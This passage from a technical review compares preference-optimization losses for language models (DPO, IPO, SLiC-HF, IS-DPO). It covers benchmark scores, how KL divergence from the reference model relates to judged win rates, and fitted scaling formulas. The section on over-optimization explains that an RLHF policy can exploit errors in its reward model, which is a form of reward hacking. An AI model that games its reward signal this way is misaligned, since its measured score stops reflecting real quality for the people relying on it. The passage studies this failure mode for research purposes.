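| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench |
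|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1 | 26.0 | 22.3 | 8.1 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 40.3 | 32.6 | 8.0 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 35.6 | 30.5 | 8.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 24.1 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 8.1 |

DPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard but comes last on MT-Bench. The SLiC-HF row uses the original method, which has no reference policy in its margin, so it does not test the hinge loss of the GPO family. The scores are evidence that the methods can differ in quality, but they come without KL divergences, so they are not evidence that regularization causes the differences.

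### Win rates that rise and then fall

In the experiment with the 11-billion-parameter judge, win rates first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. This pattern, in which the policy keeps moving away from the reference after its answers have stopped improving, is called over-optimization. With the logistic loss, policies trained at β = 0.01 quickly reached large KL divergences and lost quality. At β = 100 they stayed so close to the reference that they never reached the best win rates.

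RLHF has a similar curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the law that Gao and colleagues found in 2023, in which true quality at first grows like the square root of the KL divergence, then declines past some point. The usual explanation is that the policy exploits errors in the reward model, so it was not obvious that offline methods, which have no reward model, would show the same decline.

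Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the decline in more detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human summaries in the dataset on 256 held-out posts.

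All three methods over-optimized. At low β, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. With a batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, only slightly longer than the 150-step learning-rate warmup. The GPO experiments could not have located a peak this early, because at their stated batch size of 32, the first win-rate checkpoint came after 64,000 pairs.

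IPO generally reached lower KL divergences than DPO and SLiC at the same β and was less prone to over-optimization, which agrees with the GPO result that the squared loss regularizes most strongly. DPO and SLiC performed alike, although κ is ½ for DPO and 0 for SLiC, which is again hard to reconcile with a ranking by curvature alone.

Comparing losses at equal β favours whichever loss regularizes more strongly at that β, so such a comparison doesn't show that IPO gives better summaries at a given distance from the reference. When Tang and colleagues combined all values of β and plotted win rate against the KL divergence, the curves for the six losses nearly coincided. The evidence from Rafailov and colleagues does suggest that IPO makes the distance easier to control, especially at 6.9 billion parameters, where it showed little or no over-optimization.

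Model size also mattered. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences, gave worse summaries and began to over-optimize almost immediately. But in the DPO runs that Song and colleagues used as a baseline for HyPO, the larger model ended further from its reference than the smaller one did.

To describe the curves, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from RLHF,

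R = x(a − b log x), where x is the square root of the KL divergence.

They used the GPT-4 win rate for R and fitted a and b. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in x fit about as well as the formula, so the data do not distinguish between the two. If R measures the gain over the starting model, the formula implies that the gain peaks at x = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when x is e times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

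The training statistics predicted the decline poorly. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to either the final loss or the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly. For IPO, it was weakly related to ranking accuracy, but only because larger models did better on both. A fall in the log-probabilities of the preferred responses did not reliably indicate a decline either, because win rates improved early in the fall and declined only later.

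Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether longer answers explained the decline, since models trained with DPO tend to favor them. Correcting for length changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the over-optimization. They found similar curves with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on dialogue.

Nguyen and colleagues later found the same overall pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for two passes over Reddit summaries labelled by a separate reward model. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined while the KL divergence grew. Adding a fine-tuning term or a length correction did not prevent this, but χPO largely did.

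The paper's own remedy, IS-DPO, reweights the recorded pairs to approximate training on fresh samples. It multiplies the loss on each pair by the product of the two probability ratios π(y)/π_ref(y), capped at a maximum value. At β = 0.01, IS-DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30 and did not decline. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference than the other methods and still did better, so it does not regularize more in every setting.

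IS-DPO's success does not clearly show that a better KL gradient solves the problem, because the average probability ratio also fell during training, which shrank the updates. If both responses in a pair have log-ratios of −3, the pair keeps only 0.25% of its original weight. Nguyen and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping, which could prevent much of the decline without correcting the gradient.

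Judged win rates may not capture all the abilities that a policy loses during training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that models forgot more of their earlier abilities when their KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, was larger. Reinforcement learning reached similar performance on the new task with a smaller divergence. The paper did not test preference losses, but its result is a reason to prefer the policy with the lower KL divergence when two policies have equal win rates.

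### When a smaller β keeps the policy closer

In both 2024 studies, a smaller β usually allowed a larger KL divergence. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that this pattern can reverse. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference data with plain gradient descent, which does not rescale gradients. With the learning rate fixed, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final KL divergence from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, but at still smaller values of β, training hardly changed the policy.

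The linear term of the expansion explains the results at very small β. This term is proportional to β, so the steps are also very small. Gradients measured at the start of training were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

Kruzhilov's model of the whole curve assumes that training effectively stops once the gradient, βσ(−βρ), falls below some threshold τ. The margin at that point is

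ρ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1) for β > 2τ.

If β is less than 2τ, training never starts. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further. With τ = 0.0006, estimated from the same series of runs, the predicted margin is 1.54 times as large at β = 0.002 as at β = 0.01. The measured KL divergences have almost exactly this ratio, but the model predicts margins, and KL divergence need not be proportional to them.

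This is consistent with the 2024 results, which used larger values of β and optimizers that rescale gradients. With AdamW, the effect appeared only when β was extremely small. For example, the policy stayed close to its reference at β = 10⁻⁶ but moved away at 10⁻³. With the usual optimizers and the β values most developers use, a larger β should still mean a smaller KL divergence.

Kruzhilov also found that two runs can have nearly the same loss throughout training and still end at very different distances from the reference. In one such pair on UltraFeedback, the first run used β = 0.01 and the second used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 percentage points. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 10.

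This happens because halving β and doubling every margin leaves the loss unchanged. Near the reference, the KL divergence grows with the square of the margins, so doubling them would multiply it by 4, which is not far from the factor of 3 on UltraFeedback. The factor of 10 shows that this rule is unreliable once policies have moved further from the reference.

Keeping the policy close to the reference policy may not require a reference term in the loss. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points to SimPO, an offline method that replaces the reference with a fixed target margin and still performs well. It concludes that a reference policy is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent offline over-optimization, and that stability depends on how the learning rate, target margin and model capacity interact. A low KL divergence at the end of a run is therefore weak evidence that the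 quadratic penalty kept the policy close, because small steps or a short run can produce the same result.
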